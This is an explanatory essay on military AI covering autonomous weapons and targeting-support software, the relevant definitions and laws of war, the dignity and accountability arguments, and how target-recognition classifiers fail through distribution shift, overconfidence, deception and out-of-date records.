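# Risks of autonomous weapons, algorithmic bias and unintended escalation in military AI

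## What are autonomous weapons and AI targeting tools, and what do they decide?

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. Armed forces use both, and the simpler autonomous weapons are old. Land mines explode when someone sets them off, and warships have for decades carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Software trained on large collections of images and signals is newer. It can pick out vehicles, buildings and people in video, radar data or intercepted messages, and militaries now use it both in weapons and in the headquarters where staff choose targets.

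Public debate often groups different systems together as "military AI". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues against this because an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. The differences between these systems are easiest to see by following a single strike from start to finish.

### The steps of a strike

Suppose a rocket launcher stands at the edge of a wood. The opposing force has to detect that something is there, identify it as an enemy launcher rather than a farm vehicle, select it over other possible targets, approve the strike, attack, and assess the damage, including any harm to people nearby.

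With little automation, people do nearly all of this work. On both sides of the war in Ukraine, it takes three to six people for one small drone to hit one target, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The crew consists of a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage.

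A decision-support system takes over much of the detecting and identifying, and sometimes part of the selecting, but a person still approves each strike. Wood and colleagues trace such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Current ones learn patterns from data. MetaConstellation, from the US company Palantir, merges feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Image models find and track vehicles and structures in the feeds, and language models search text for locations and signs of hostile intent. Palantir says users can also write rules that trigger an alert. Other tools, such as the US military's Maven Smart System and Israel's Lavender, also nominate targets. Israeli forces used Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants.

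An autonomous weapon system also takes over selecting and attacking targets. A human still gives approval, but earlier and in more general terms. Before activating the weapon, the commander approves attacks on anything that matches a description within some area and period, rather than an attack on a specific launcher.

| Step | With a decision-support system | With an autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|
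| Detect | Software scans sensor feeds and alerts staff | The weapon's sensors scan the area |
| Identify | Software labels the object, and an analyst may check the label | Software compares the sensor data with a stored description |
| Select | Software may rank candidates, and a person chooses | Software picks whatever matches |
| Approve | A person approves this target | A person has approved a type of target in advance |
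| Attack | A crew fires, or directs a weapon | The weapon fires |
| Assess | Analysts judge the damage, often with software | Some defensive guns check for a hit and fire again; otherwise people assess |

### How sensor data becomes a flag

Both kinds of system commonly rely on a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. To build one, engineers collect many examples, such as aerial photographs, and people label each one "launcher", "lorry" or "bus", for instance. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained classifier can then convert the pixels of a new photograph into a score for each category, often between 0 and 1. Our object by the wood might score 0.83 for "launcher".

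That figure reflects how closely the new image resembles the training examples with that label, based on whatever features the system learned to use. It is a true probability only if about 83 of every 100 objects with that score are launchers, and engineers have to check this on cases like those the system will process in use. The figure does not measure whether the launcher is a lawful target at that moment.

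Somebody must also set a threshold, the score at which the software raises a flag or, in an autonomous weapon, permits an attack. In a hypothetical test with 100 launchers and 900 civilian lorries, the software might flag 70 launchers and 2 lorries at a threshold of 0.9, and 95 launchers and 40 lorries at 0.6. The flagged lorries are false positives, and as long as the two groups' scores overlap, no threshold can eliminate both false positives and missed launchers.

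The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a real target, *F* the harm from a false positive and *M* the harm from a miss. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* from flagging and *p* × *M* from not flagging, so flagging is better when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). An officer who considers a wrongly flagged lorry nine times as bad as a missed launcher should therefore want a threshold of 0.9, while one who considers them equally bad should want 0.5. Choosing the threshold involves judging how much civilian risk to accept, and someone has to make that judgement before any particular target appears.

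### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The United States has had an official definition of autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers any weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The earlier edition had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been dropped, but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

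The directive distinguishes these weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that an operator sends against a particular formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that will attack any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if both contain the same electronics. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and steer the munition, as long as the operator chooses the target.

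These rules do not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a common belief that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, corrects. Their central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons also need the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. The wording may change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that.

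The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to strengthen the laws of war, defines these weapons in similar words but also describes how they work. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a person activates the weapon, and information from its sensors then triggers the use of force based on a target profile. A target profile is the set of sensor or data features that a system treats as marking a target, such as the shape, heat, radar signature, speed or weight of a type of vehicle. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British campaign group Article 36, had proposed using the concept to help define these weapons. Because the weapon responds to a profile, the person who activates it generally does not know which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

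A target profile does not require AI. A pressure mine has a profile with one feature, weight, so the ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines and cyber capabilities. An autonomous weapon also need not use the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model in an autonomous weapon.

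Two similar definitions of autonomous weapons can produce very different lists of weapons. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development. The ICRC considers their use in war "already a reality", and lists mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and the automatic defences of ships and armoured vehicles. It adds that, except for mines, forces generally use these weapons against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene.

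CSIS would extend the term to the software that assigns targets to whole fleets of drones. It argues that this software now makes the lethal decision and that a definition centred on the munition misses it. One version of the proposal covers software that selects and engages targets with no further human intervention, which is a natural extension of the existing test. The other covers any software agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include many decision-support tools that the ICRC deliberately treats separately. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the current definitions over replacing them.

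The ICRC also objects to the word "decision" here. In its view, a machine carries out technical tasks, and the decision to attack always belongs to the person who launches the weapon. On that view, commanders cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the software made the decision.

The wording matters to governments because a definition determines which weapons a treaty would restrict. A broad definition could cover defences that navies have relied on for years, while a narrow one could leave out most of what armies are now buying. Governments also disagree about the human role. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control", meaning that people should understand each use of force and be able to direct or stop it. That phrase has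 no agreed definition either. Delegations still disagreed sharply about such language when they met in Geneva in March 2026 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

### In, on and out of the loop

A looser vocabulary describes where the person stands. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches it to the directive's categories.

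A weapon has a human *in the loop* when a person selects each target. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, a soldier finds a tank in the sight, locks on and fires, and the missile then steers itself to the tank.

With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, does this in its automatic mode. It searches for incoming objects, tracks them, checks their speed and course against set criteria and opens fire. This is automated because there is so little time to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, and the supervisor would have to notice a mistake and intervene within that time.

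When a human is *out of the loop*, the weapon can attack without human supervision. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, flies to an area, circles until it detects emissions from an enemy radar, and dives into the source. No operator chooses the radar or confirms the attack.

The directive classes Phalanx in automatic mode as autonomous because its operators can override it but don't have to choose each target. However, the directive exempts supervised systems from the senior review if they defend crewed ships or bases against objects such as missiles. The "loop" terms are informal. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the directive's 2023 edition, noted that "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. A weapon can also move between categories when its crew changes the mode or when jamming cuts the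 radio link used to supervise it.

### The three duties of the law

International humanitarian law, the law of war, applies whatever the weapon. For attacks it imposes three main duties.

Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only fighters and military objectives. They must also spare fighters who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

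All three depend on circumstances. A warship is a military objective by nature, but a house becomes one only through its use, and may stop being one within the hour. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person in seconds. The ICRC concludes that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so the user must judge at that moment whether every strike that might follow would be lawful. It considers this possible only under tight limits on the targets, the area and the time.

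### Escalation

The law of war mainly protects people within a conflict. A separate danger is that the conflict itself escalates, which the ICRC (2026) lists among its concerns about autonomous weapons. Escalation is a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side considers significant. A government can therefore escalate a conflict through an act that only its opponent considers significant.

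Escalation is deliberate when a government intends it, as when it bombs a capital to force a surrender. It is inadvertent when a government intends the act but does not foresee its effect on the opponent. An air force might destroy a radar to protect its aircraft, without realising that the other side also relies on it for warning of a nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when the act itself is unintended, as when a ship's automatic defences fire on a patrol aircraft that nobody meant to attack. Unintended escalation includes both the inadvertent and accidental kinds.

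Critics of military AI warn that letting machines use force removes the person who might have held back, that identification errors harm some groups more than others, and that crises between major powers can escalate without any government wanting them to. The same mistake can lead to more than one of these outcomes. If the software makes a wrong or biased identification and a hurried officer approves it, the strike may kill civilians. If the strike hits another state's people or equipment, that state's government may take it for a deliberate attack.

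## Is it wrong to let a machine decide to kill, and who answers for its mistakes?

Some critics would oppose an autonomous weapon even if it never misidentified a target. They object to handing over the choice to kill, because a person activates the weapon and it then kills someone whom nobody has considered individually. Other critics say that software cannot make the judgements the law of war requires, or that nobody could fairly answer for its mistakes. Heller (2023), a scholar of international law, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that nearly every critique of these weapons rests on the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human. He disputes that idea. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) doubted that he and his critics would ever agree.

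Better sensors might one day overcome the objection that autonomous weapons misidentify civilians. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for objections that no improvement in the technology could remove.

### Killing without considering the person

The argument from dignity covers enemy soldiers, whom the law generally allows an attacker to kill, as well as civilians. It runs roughly like this:

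1. Killing a person is permissible, even in war, only if someone considers that person's life and the reasons for taking it.
2. A machine cannot do this, because it does not understand what a life is worth and cannot act for moral reasons.
3. Nobody else does it either, because whoever activated the weapon approved a type of target and not this individual.
4. Killing people with autonomous weapons is therefore wrong, however accurate the weapons are.

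Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, brought this argument to the UN Human Rights Council. He described the view that a human being somewhere must make the decision to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each death. Heyns pointed out that people let machines judge whether a tennis ball is out, but not whether a defendant is guilty. He also recognized that if the argument is sound, no level of technical performance could justify the weapons.

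The philosopher Peter Asaro takes the comparison with courts further in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), starting from the rights to life and due process. A defendant can question a rule, or argue that it does not fit the circumstances, before people who can understand the argument. In Asaro's view, a program could not replace those people however well it performed, because human judgement is part of what makes the process justice. He derives a duty not to let machines initiate lethal force unless a human has determined that it is legitimate "in each and every case". The analogy is loose, since attackers do not owe an enemy soldier a hearing and may lawfully shoot him while he sleeps.

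Some weapons that have a person in the loop also fail Asaro's standard. He writes that someone with little training who watches a list of targets stream past and presses a button to approve each one may be no better than an automaton. If the dignity argument works, it also applies to decision-support systems whose users approve targets too quickly to think about them.

Purves and colleagues give two arguments that a machine could not act for moral reasons. One is that a program needs explicit rules, but moral judgement does not reduce to rules, because any list of them will eventually give an answer that a sensible person can see is wrong. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post on their paper, replies that machine learning may avoid this problem, since a system can infer patterns from many sample cases without anyone writing the principles down. Target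 classifiers already learn this way, so the claim about explicit rules now looks weak. Philosophers have not settled the separate question of whether a learned pattern could ever amount to moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues' other argument is about motive. They imagine an army recruiting a sociopath who obeys the law of war perfectly but cares nothing for the people he kills. They expect most readers to be uneasy about a policy of sending such people to war, and they think autonomous weapons resemble them in the relevant way. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, answers that real soldiers do not always act for ideal reasons either, and that deploying autonomous weapons can be morally preferable. Purves and colleagues do not argue for an absolute ban. They think there is a strong reason against using the weapons, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes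 could outweigh it.

### The reply from artillery, and the reply from numbers

Ordinary weapons also fail the dignity argument's test. A gun crew firing at map coordinates 20 kilometres away does not know whether the shell will kill an officer, a cook or a conscript about to desert. Nobody considers these people individually, and they are no better off than people killed by an autonomous drone. A strict duty to consider each person would rule out most artillery and much bombing. Gunners do choose where and when to fire, as critics can point out, but so does a commander who launches a loitering munition. The commander chooses a larger area and a longer period, so the difference is one of degree.

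The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, concludes in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the strongest version of the dignity argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just the means by which its users kill, whether it disrespects the enemy depends largely on convention, much as societies differ over what counts as an insult to the dead. Sparrow thinks this weaker version is still enough to support a ban. If he is right, the strongest version is unavailable to anyone who accepts the ICRC's view that the decision to attack always belongs to the person who launches the weapon, because on that view the robot is not the killer.

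Defenders also argue that the number of people wrongly killed matters most, a case the roboticist Ronald Arkin has made for many years. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he assumes that people will go on fighting wars and asks how to reduce the harm. He compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave. The philosopher Kevin Schieman notes that Arkin relies on a US Army mental-health survey from the Iraq war, in which soldiers expressed permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* adds that soldiers in the survey admitted to war crimes, had seen others go unreported, and often did not know what counted as a war crime.

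Arkin argues that a robot could do better than a soldier, partly because it does not have to protect itself and so can hold fire when it is unsure who someone is. Heyns, who took this argument seriously, gave the example of a soldier who shoots an unknown figure out of fear, where a robot could move closer and fire only if the figure fired first. Robots also don't feel anger after losing a friend, and they may carry better sensors. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that turns the law of war and a mission's orders into constraints and blocks any action that breaks one. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he accepts the weapons on the condition that they cause fewer non-combatant casualties than soldiers do. If they do, there may even be a moral duty to use them, according to the guest article *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*.

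*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, sets a lower standard for deployment. It argues that states must deploy autonomous weapons once these comply with the law as well as crewed drones do on average, because states should spare their own troops needless danger and psychological harm.

The survey that Arkin cites shows that soldiers fall short of the law, but not that a machine would do better, which depends on error rates in real conditions. Philosophical Disquisitions presents a hypothetical in which a soldier picks a morally wrong target 20% of the time and a machine does so 5% of the time. The soldier would then be the better choice only if killing by machine were bad enough in itself to outweigh the machine's lower error rate.

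Suppose a soldier and a machine each carry out 100 strikes, and each strike kills one person. Let *h* and *m* be the soldier's and the machine's rates of wrongful killing, and let *d* be the added indignity of being killed by a machine, as a fraction of the wrong of killing someone who should have been spared. The soldier's total wrong is 100*h* and the machine's is 100*m* + 100*d*, so the machine is better whenever *d* is less than *h* − *m*. In the blog's example, anyone who prefers the soldier has to hold that the indignity is more than 15% as bad as a wrongful death. If the rates were 6% and 5%, they would only have to hold that it is more than 1% as bad. Someone who thinks delegation is forbidden outright will reject this calculation, but Purves and colleagues accept that accuracy can outweigh their objection, so they need some figure for *d*.

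Asaro's more practical answer to Arkin is that if a machine distinguishes civilians from fighters better than soldiers can, an army can use it to advise soldiers while a person still makes the choice. Remote control already takes crews out of danger, which removes much of the fear that leads to mistakes. This answer is persuasive for slow operations with a good radio link, but less so when an enemy jams the link or an attack leaves only seconds to respond. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, expected jamming and time pressure to push armies towards removing the human. The dignity objection hardly applies to shipboard guns that shoot down missiles, since they fire at objects.

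A count of wrongful deaths leaves out another harm. Soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill, and Heyns worried that machines built to meet the legal minimum would remove that possibility. *Crimes of Dispassion* extends the concern to the people who use the weapons, arguing that such technology makes killing routine and wears down their moral restraint. An engineer could program some mercy, for instance by having the weapon ignore anyone who is running away, but this would reproduce only the kinds of mercy somebody had thought of beforehand.

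### Can software judge surrender and proportionality?

A legal objection does not depend on dignity at all. It says that autonomous weapons would break the existing law:

1. An attack is lawful only if someone judges, from the circumstances at the time, that the target is not protected and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive.
2. Software cannot make these judgements.
3. An autonomous weapon attacks without a person making them.
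4. Its attacks are therefore unlawful.

Proportionality is the harder judgement to automate. Heyns notes that lawyers explain it with phrases like "common sense", "good faith" and the "reasonable military commander". No formula converts a target's military value into a number of civilian lives, and that value keeps changing. A bridge may be well worth destroying while an enemy column is approaching it but worth very little once the column has crossed.

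Telling fighters from civilians can be just as difficult where fighters wear no uniform. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and Asaro lists the three conditions for this in the ICRC's guidance. The act must be likely to cause military harm, to kill or injure protected people, or to destroy protected things. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to support one side of the conflict against the other. A man firing a rifle from a shop doorway could look the same on camera whether he is shooting at a patrol to help the other side or defending his shop against looters. He is a lawful target only in the first case, because shots fired at looters have no connection with the war.

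Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) also treated weapons as fully autonomous if their human supervision was too limited to make a practical difference.

The weak step is the claim that software cannot make such judgements. Asaro argued in 2012 that law, unlike chess, needs interpretation, and that no known program could weigh conflicting readings of a case. Programs have since become much better at interpreting ambiguous language and images, so it would be rash to say that they never could make these judgements. Heyns acknowledged that people also misjudge these situations. However, an autonomous weapon may not run the most capable software available, and a small drone that has lost its radio link can use only the software it has on board.

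The best legal reply to critics of autonomous weapons does not depend on clever software. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, argues that Human Rights Watch confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. An artillery shell cannot judge proportionality, but nobody considers shells unlawful for that reason, because the gunner's commander makes the judgement.

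The reply for autonomous weapons is that commanders make the decision before launch, when they set limits on targets, area and time. Heyns reports a similar division of labour, in which commanders would assess proportionality, at least initially, and leave other tasks to the machine. He thought that a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the laws of war, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes Burri (2018), who similarly argues that the machine need not deliberate, provided that a conscientious officer uses it only where it can recognise conditions sufficient for a permissible attack.

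### When the situation changes after launch

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a valley for two hours and attack any rocket launcher it finds. Reconnaissance shows no civilians nearby, and the launchers have been shelling a town, so the decision to send it is sound. Forty minutes later, families fleeing along the valley road stop to rest beside a launcher. The munition matches the launcher to its target profile and attacks.

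A person watching would have had to call off the attack, but here nobody is watching. Circumstances can also change while a shell is in flight, but that lasts perhaps a minute. If there is a 0.5% chance each minute of a change that would make the attack unlawful, the chance of at least one such change over *t* minutes is 1 − 0.995^*t*. That gives 0.5% for a one-minute flight, about 5% for ten minutes and about 45% for two hours. These figures are only illustrative and ignore that some changes reverse themselves, but they show why a judgement made at launch becomes less reliable over time.

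Commanders can respond by narrowing the limits. Ten minutes over empty sea puts civilians at far less risk than two hours over a road that refugees might use. Commanders can also assume that civilians may arrive, and launch only if the strike would be proportionate even then. This reply is convincing when the time is short, the place is empty and the target is plainly military, but it is weak over long periods or in towns.

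Surrender is a harder test, because tighter limits on time and area help less. Imagine that no families arrive, but the launcher's crew see the attacker's troops approaching, climb out and raise their hands. The launcher is still a lawful target but the crew are not, and a munition that recognises only the shape of the vehicle will not detect them. Long-range artillery often offers no chance to surrender either, as defenders of these weapons can point out, but observers commonly direct artillery fire and can stop it. An army that replaces those observers with an unwatched munition removes the people who would have noticed the surrender. The duty to take feasible precautions arguably requires the army to keep a video link and an abort command wherever it can.

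The objection is strongest against weapons that target people directly, since anyone they approach might be wounded or trying to surrender. It supports strict limits on how armies use autonomous weapons, and a strong case against using them on people, but it does not show that every attack with one is unlawful.

### Who could be liable

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so because its software has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops, and not because it malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the software made the decision.

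Andreas Matthias had called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about learning machines in general. Sparrow's version is an argument about war:

1. A war can be fought justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to kill, it is unfair to hold its programmer or commander responsible and impossible to hold the machine responsible.
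3. Using such weapons is therefore unjust.

Sparrow bases the requirement partly on respect. Enemies are owed at least an assurance that someone will take responsibility for killing them, and their relatives may ask who did it and why. The requirement is also practical, because courts cannot enforce the laws of war if there is nobody to prosecute. Human Rights Watch made the legal version of the argument in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*. It was still pressing governments to act in November 2026, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*.

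The **programmer** or manufacturer could be guilty of a crime for deliberately building a weapon to attack civilians, and could owe damages for careless design or for hiding a known defect. Liability becomes doubtful when the maker has disclosed the weapon's limits and the army uses it anyway. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer of a system that keeps learning after delivery to blaming parents for what their grown children do. Heyns adds that so many people contribute to an autonomous weapon that perhaps none of them understands the whole system, and that victims would usually have little money and have to sue in a foreign country.

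The **commander** is the most natural defendant. Ordering an attack on civilians is a war crime whatever the weapon, and so is launching an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Commanders also answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. That rule fits autonomous weapons badly, because a machine does not commit crimes in the legal sense and cannot be punished. Heyns also asks whether commanders would understand the programming well enough to deserve conviction. Sparrow accepts that a commander answers for an autonomous weapon as for artillery, as long as "autonomous" only means somewhat unpredictable. If the machine really chose its own targets, he says, convicting the commander would punish them for a choice they did not control.

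The **operator**, who activates or supervises the weapon, is liable for continuing an attack after seeing that the target is a civilian. Operators can only be held liable on this basis if they have the time and information to see it. Sparrow's example is a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the software mislabels an aircraft, the pilot's decision to fire rests on an error made by another person or by the machine. Asaro thinks that designing a system that puts people in this position is itself irresponsible, which brings responsibility back to the makers and the officials who bought it.

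The **state** is responsible for violations by its armed forces even when no individual is guilty, and may have to pay compensation. Heyns suggested giving state responsibility more weight, although it does not help against armed groups that are not states. It is also hard to enforce because foreign courts often refuse to hear claims against a state for what its forces did in war. If an attack was a reasonable mistake and broke no rule, the state has no legal duty to pay compensation.

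The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow considers punishing it by docking its wages or destroying it, but concludes that punishment is meaningless unless the recipient can suffer. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but are too young to be blamed.

### How large is the gap?

The obvious reply to Sparrow is that the law has never required a culprit for every wrongful death. War crimes generally require intent, or recklessness before some courts. If a careful pilot bombs a wedding because of faulty intelligence, nobody may be guilty of anything, and no one concludes that piloted aircraft are unlawful weapons. Sparrow agrees that accidents happen, but he objects to weapons that make it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible.

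Whether anyone is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills someone wrongfully depends on how people came to use it. A commander who sends one into a crowded market knowing what it will do is guilty of a war crime, as with any other weapon. One who doesn't check whether it can recognise civilians is at least arguably reckless. Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that the ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to determine who deserves blame for wrongful killings by these weapons. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) accept Sparrow's starting point in just war theory but deny that responsibility is the crucial question. Sparrow's bomber, which acts on its own reasons, is a future machine, and he wrote that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray.

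Blame can be easier to assign for software's mistakes than for soldiers', because software can repeat the same mistake many times. If a classifier mistakes ambulances for military lorries, every copy of it may do the same. A commander could say the first error was unexpected, but not after ten reports of it.

Criminal courts often cannot convict anyone of a war crime for carelessness that falls short of recklessness, such as testing a weapon in too few conditions or skimming its manual. This gap in accountability exists for human soldiers too, but autonomous weapons may widen it by turning what would have been one soldier's deliberate act into small lapses by many engineers, testers and officers.

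Heyns lists several ways governments could shrink the responsibility gap: assigning responsibility before anyone uses the weapon, dividing it among those involved, and installing recorders and reviewing the footage after every lethal use. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. Consent would make punishing that person less unfair, but it might not satisfy relatives who want to know why someone died. Few people would probably volunteer if the penalties were real.

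### If the weapon never made a mistake

A weapon could identify every person and object correctly and still break the legal rule of proportionality, because knowing that six civilians are beside a launcher does not settle whether destroying it is worth their lives. Perfect recognition would not have saved the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example either, since the aircraft that bombed them had identified them correctly.

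Suppose the weapon also judged proportionality and surrender as well as the best commander. The legal objection would then fail, except for Asaro's claim that the law implicitly requires a human to judge. Most of the responsibility gap would close too, because there would be no unlawful killings to answer for, and the officer who launched the weapon could accept responsibility for the lawful ones without risking an unfair conviction.

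The dignity argument would still apply to a perfect machine, because it never depended on mistakes, but it would be harder to defend. On the earlier figures, such a machine would prevent 20 wrongful deaths in every 100 strikes, and anyone who still wanted a soldier to decide would have to justify those deaths. Asaro would have the machine advise and a person decide. But a soldier who always followed the advice would be the automaton he warns about, and one who attacked against it would be killing someone unlawfully. The soldier could usefully reject the advice only to spare someone the law allowed them to kill.

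## How do target-recognition systems fail?

Target-recognition software fails in several well-understood ways, and some of these failures have killed people. How often its flags are wrong also depends on where an armed force uses it, so a program that is reliable in a desert can be dangerous in a town.

### Unfamiliar conditions

If most of the launcher photographs in a classifier's training set were taken in a desert in summer, it may learn to recognise launchers partly by sharp shadows and the contrast between dark paint and pale sand, which disappear in snow. It may then give a launcher too low a score and miss it, or mistake a snow-covered lorry for a launcher. Engineers call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use *distribution shift*. Weather and terrain can cause it, as can a vehicle that the enemy introduces after the training data is collected.

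Maven, the US military's main targeting software, has struggled in conditions that differ from its training data. Its first director, quoted in IBTimes UK's *What is Project Maven*, said a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals absent from the training videos. His team therefore spent the first five days of a deployment refining the algorithm. Years later, Maven's algorithms performed poorly on Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Retraining helps, but a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021–22 the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

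The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, concludes that target-recognition algorithms are reliable only in settings consistent with their training. Larger and more varied training sets widen the range of those settings, but they cannot include a vehicle that nobody yet knows about.

### High scores for meaningless images

Software often fails to give low scores to unfamiliar objects because of the way many classifiers calculate them. The program computes a raw number *z* for each category, then converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1. The score for category *i* is e^*z*ᵢ divided by the sum of e^*z* over all the categories.

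Suppose the categories are launcher, lorry and bus, and an image of a combine harvester produces raw numbers of 6, 1 and 0. Its score for "launcher" is about 403 / (403 + 2.7 + 1), or 0.99. The formula only compares the categories with one another and doesn't measure how unusual the image is, so a harvester that shares a few strong features with launchers can get a near-perfect score.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an experiment with images that look to people like static or wavy lines. Image classifiers labelled them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. The same classifiers were generally about as good as people at identifying ordinary objects. This worried Scharre, a former Pentagon official, because no person would make these mistakes, which makes it hard for a commander to predict when they will happen. Engineers can add a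 check that rejects unfamiliar inputs, but they can test it only on the unfamiliar inputs they think of.

### Deception

An enemy has good reason to look for inputs that cause mistakes. Scharre distinguishes hacking, which breaks into a system, from spoofing, which feeds it false data, and "behavioral hacking", which exploits its predictable reactions. An enemy might spoof a loitering munition into destroying a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar. If a defensive gun always engages the nearest object first, an attacker can exploit this by sending a decoy slightly ahead of the real missile.

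Disguise can also put civilians at risk. Suppose soldiers weld a frame onto a launcher so that its outline resembles a lorry's. The opposing army starts to overlook launchers and lowers its software's detection threshold, and the software then flags more real lorries as launchers. An enemy who captures one munition may be able to run its classifier thousands of times to search for a disguise that works against all the others.

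People fall for decoys too, but soldiers who discover a trick can change what they look for the same day, while changing a weapon's software may take much longer. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that brittleness and vulnerability to deception are largely determined by a system's design, before troops receive it. It recommends that the military certify systems before awarding contracts, so that buyers know where each one is likely to fail.

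### Out-of-date records

Software can recognise an object correctly and still lead to an attack on the wrong target. Targeting systems compare what their sensors detect with stored records, such as maps, lists of military buildings and the codes that friendly aircraft transmit. For example, a database may still list a building as a barracks even though the soldiers left last year and a school moved in. The image software correctly reports a building of the right shape at the right coordinates. A busy analyst may take this as fresh confirmation that the building is a barracks, although it shows only that the building is still standing. A sharper image of the roof would not help. Somebody has to find out who uses the building now, and this checking takes more work as the list grows.

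### The same fault in every copy

When eight US F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. According to Scharre, testing had missed how the software would react to the line, and all eight aircraft ran the same software.

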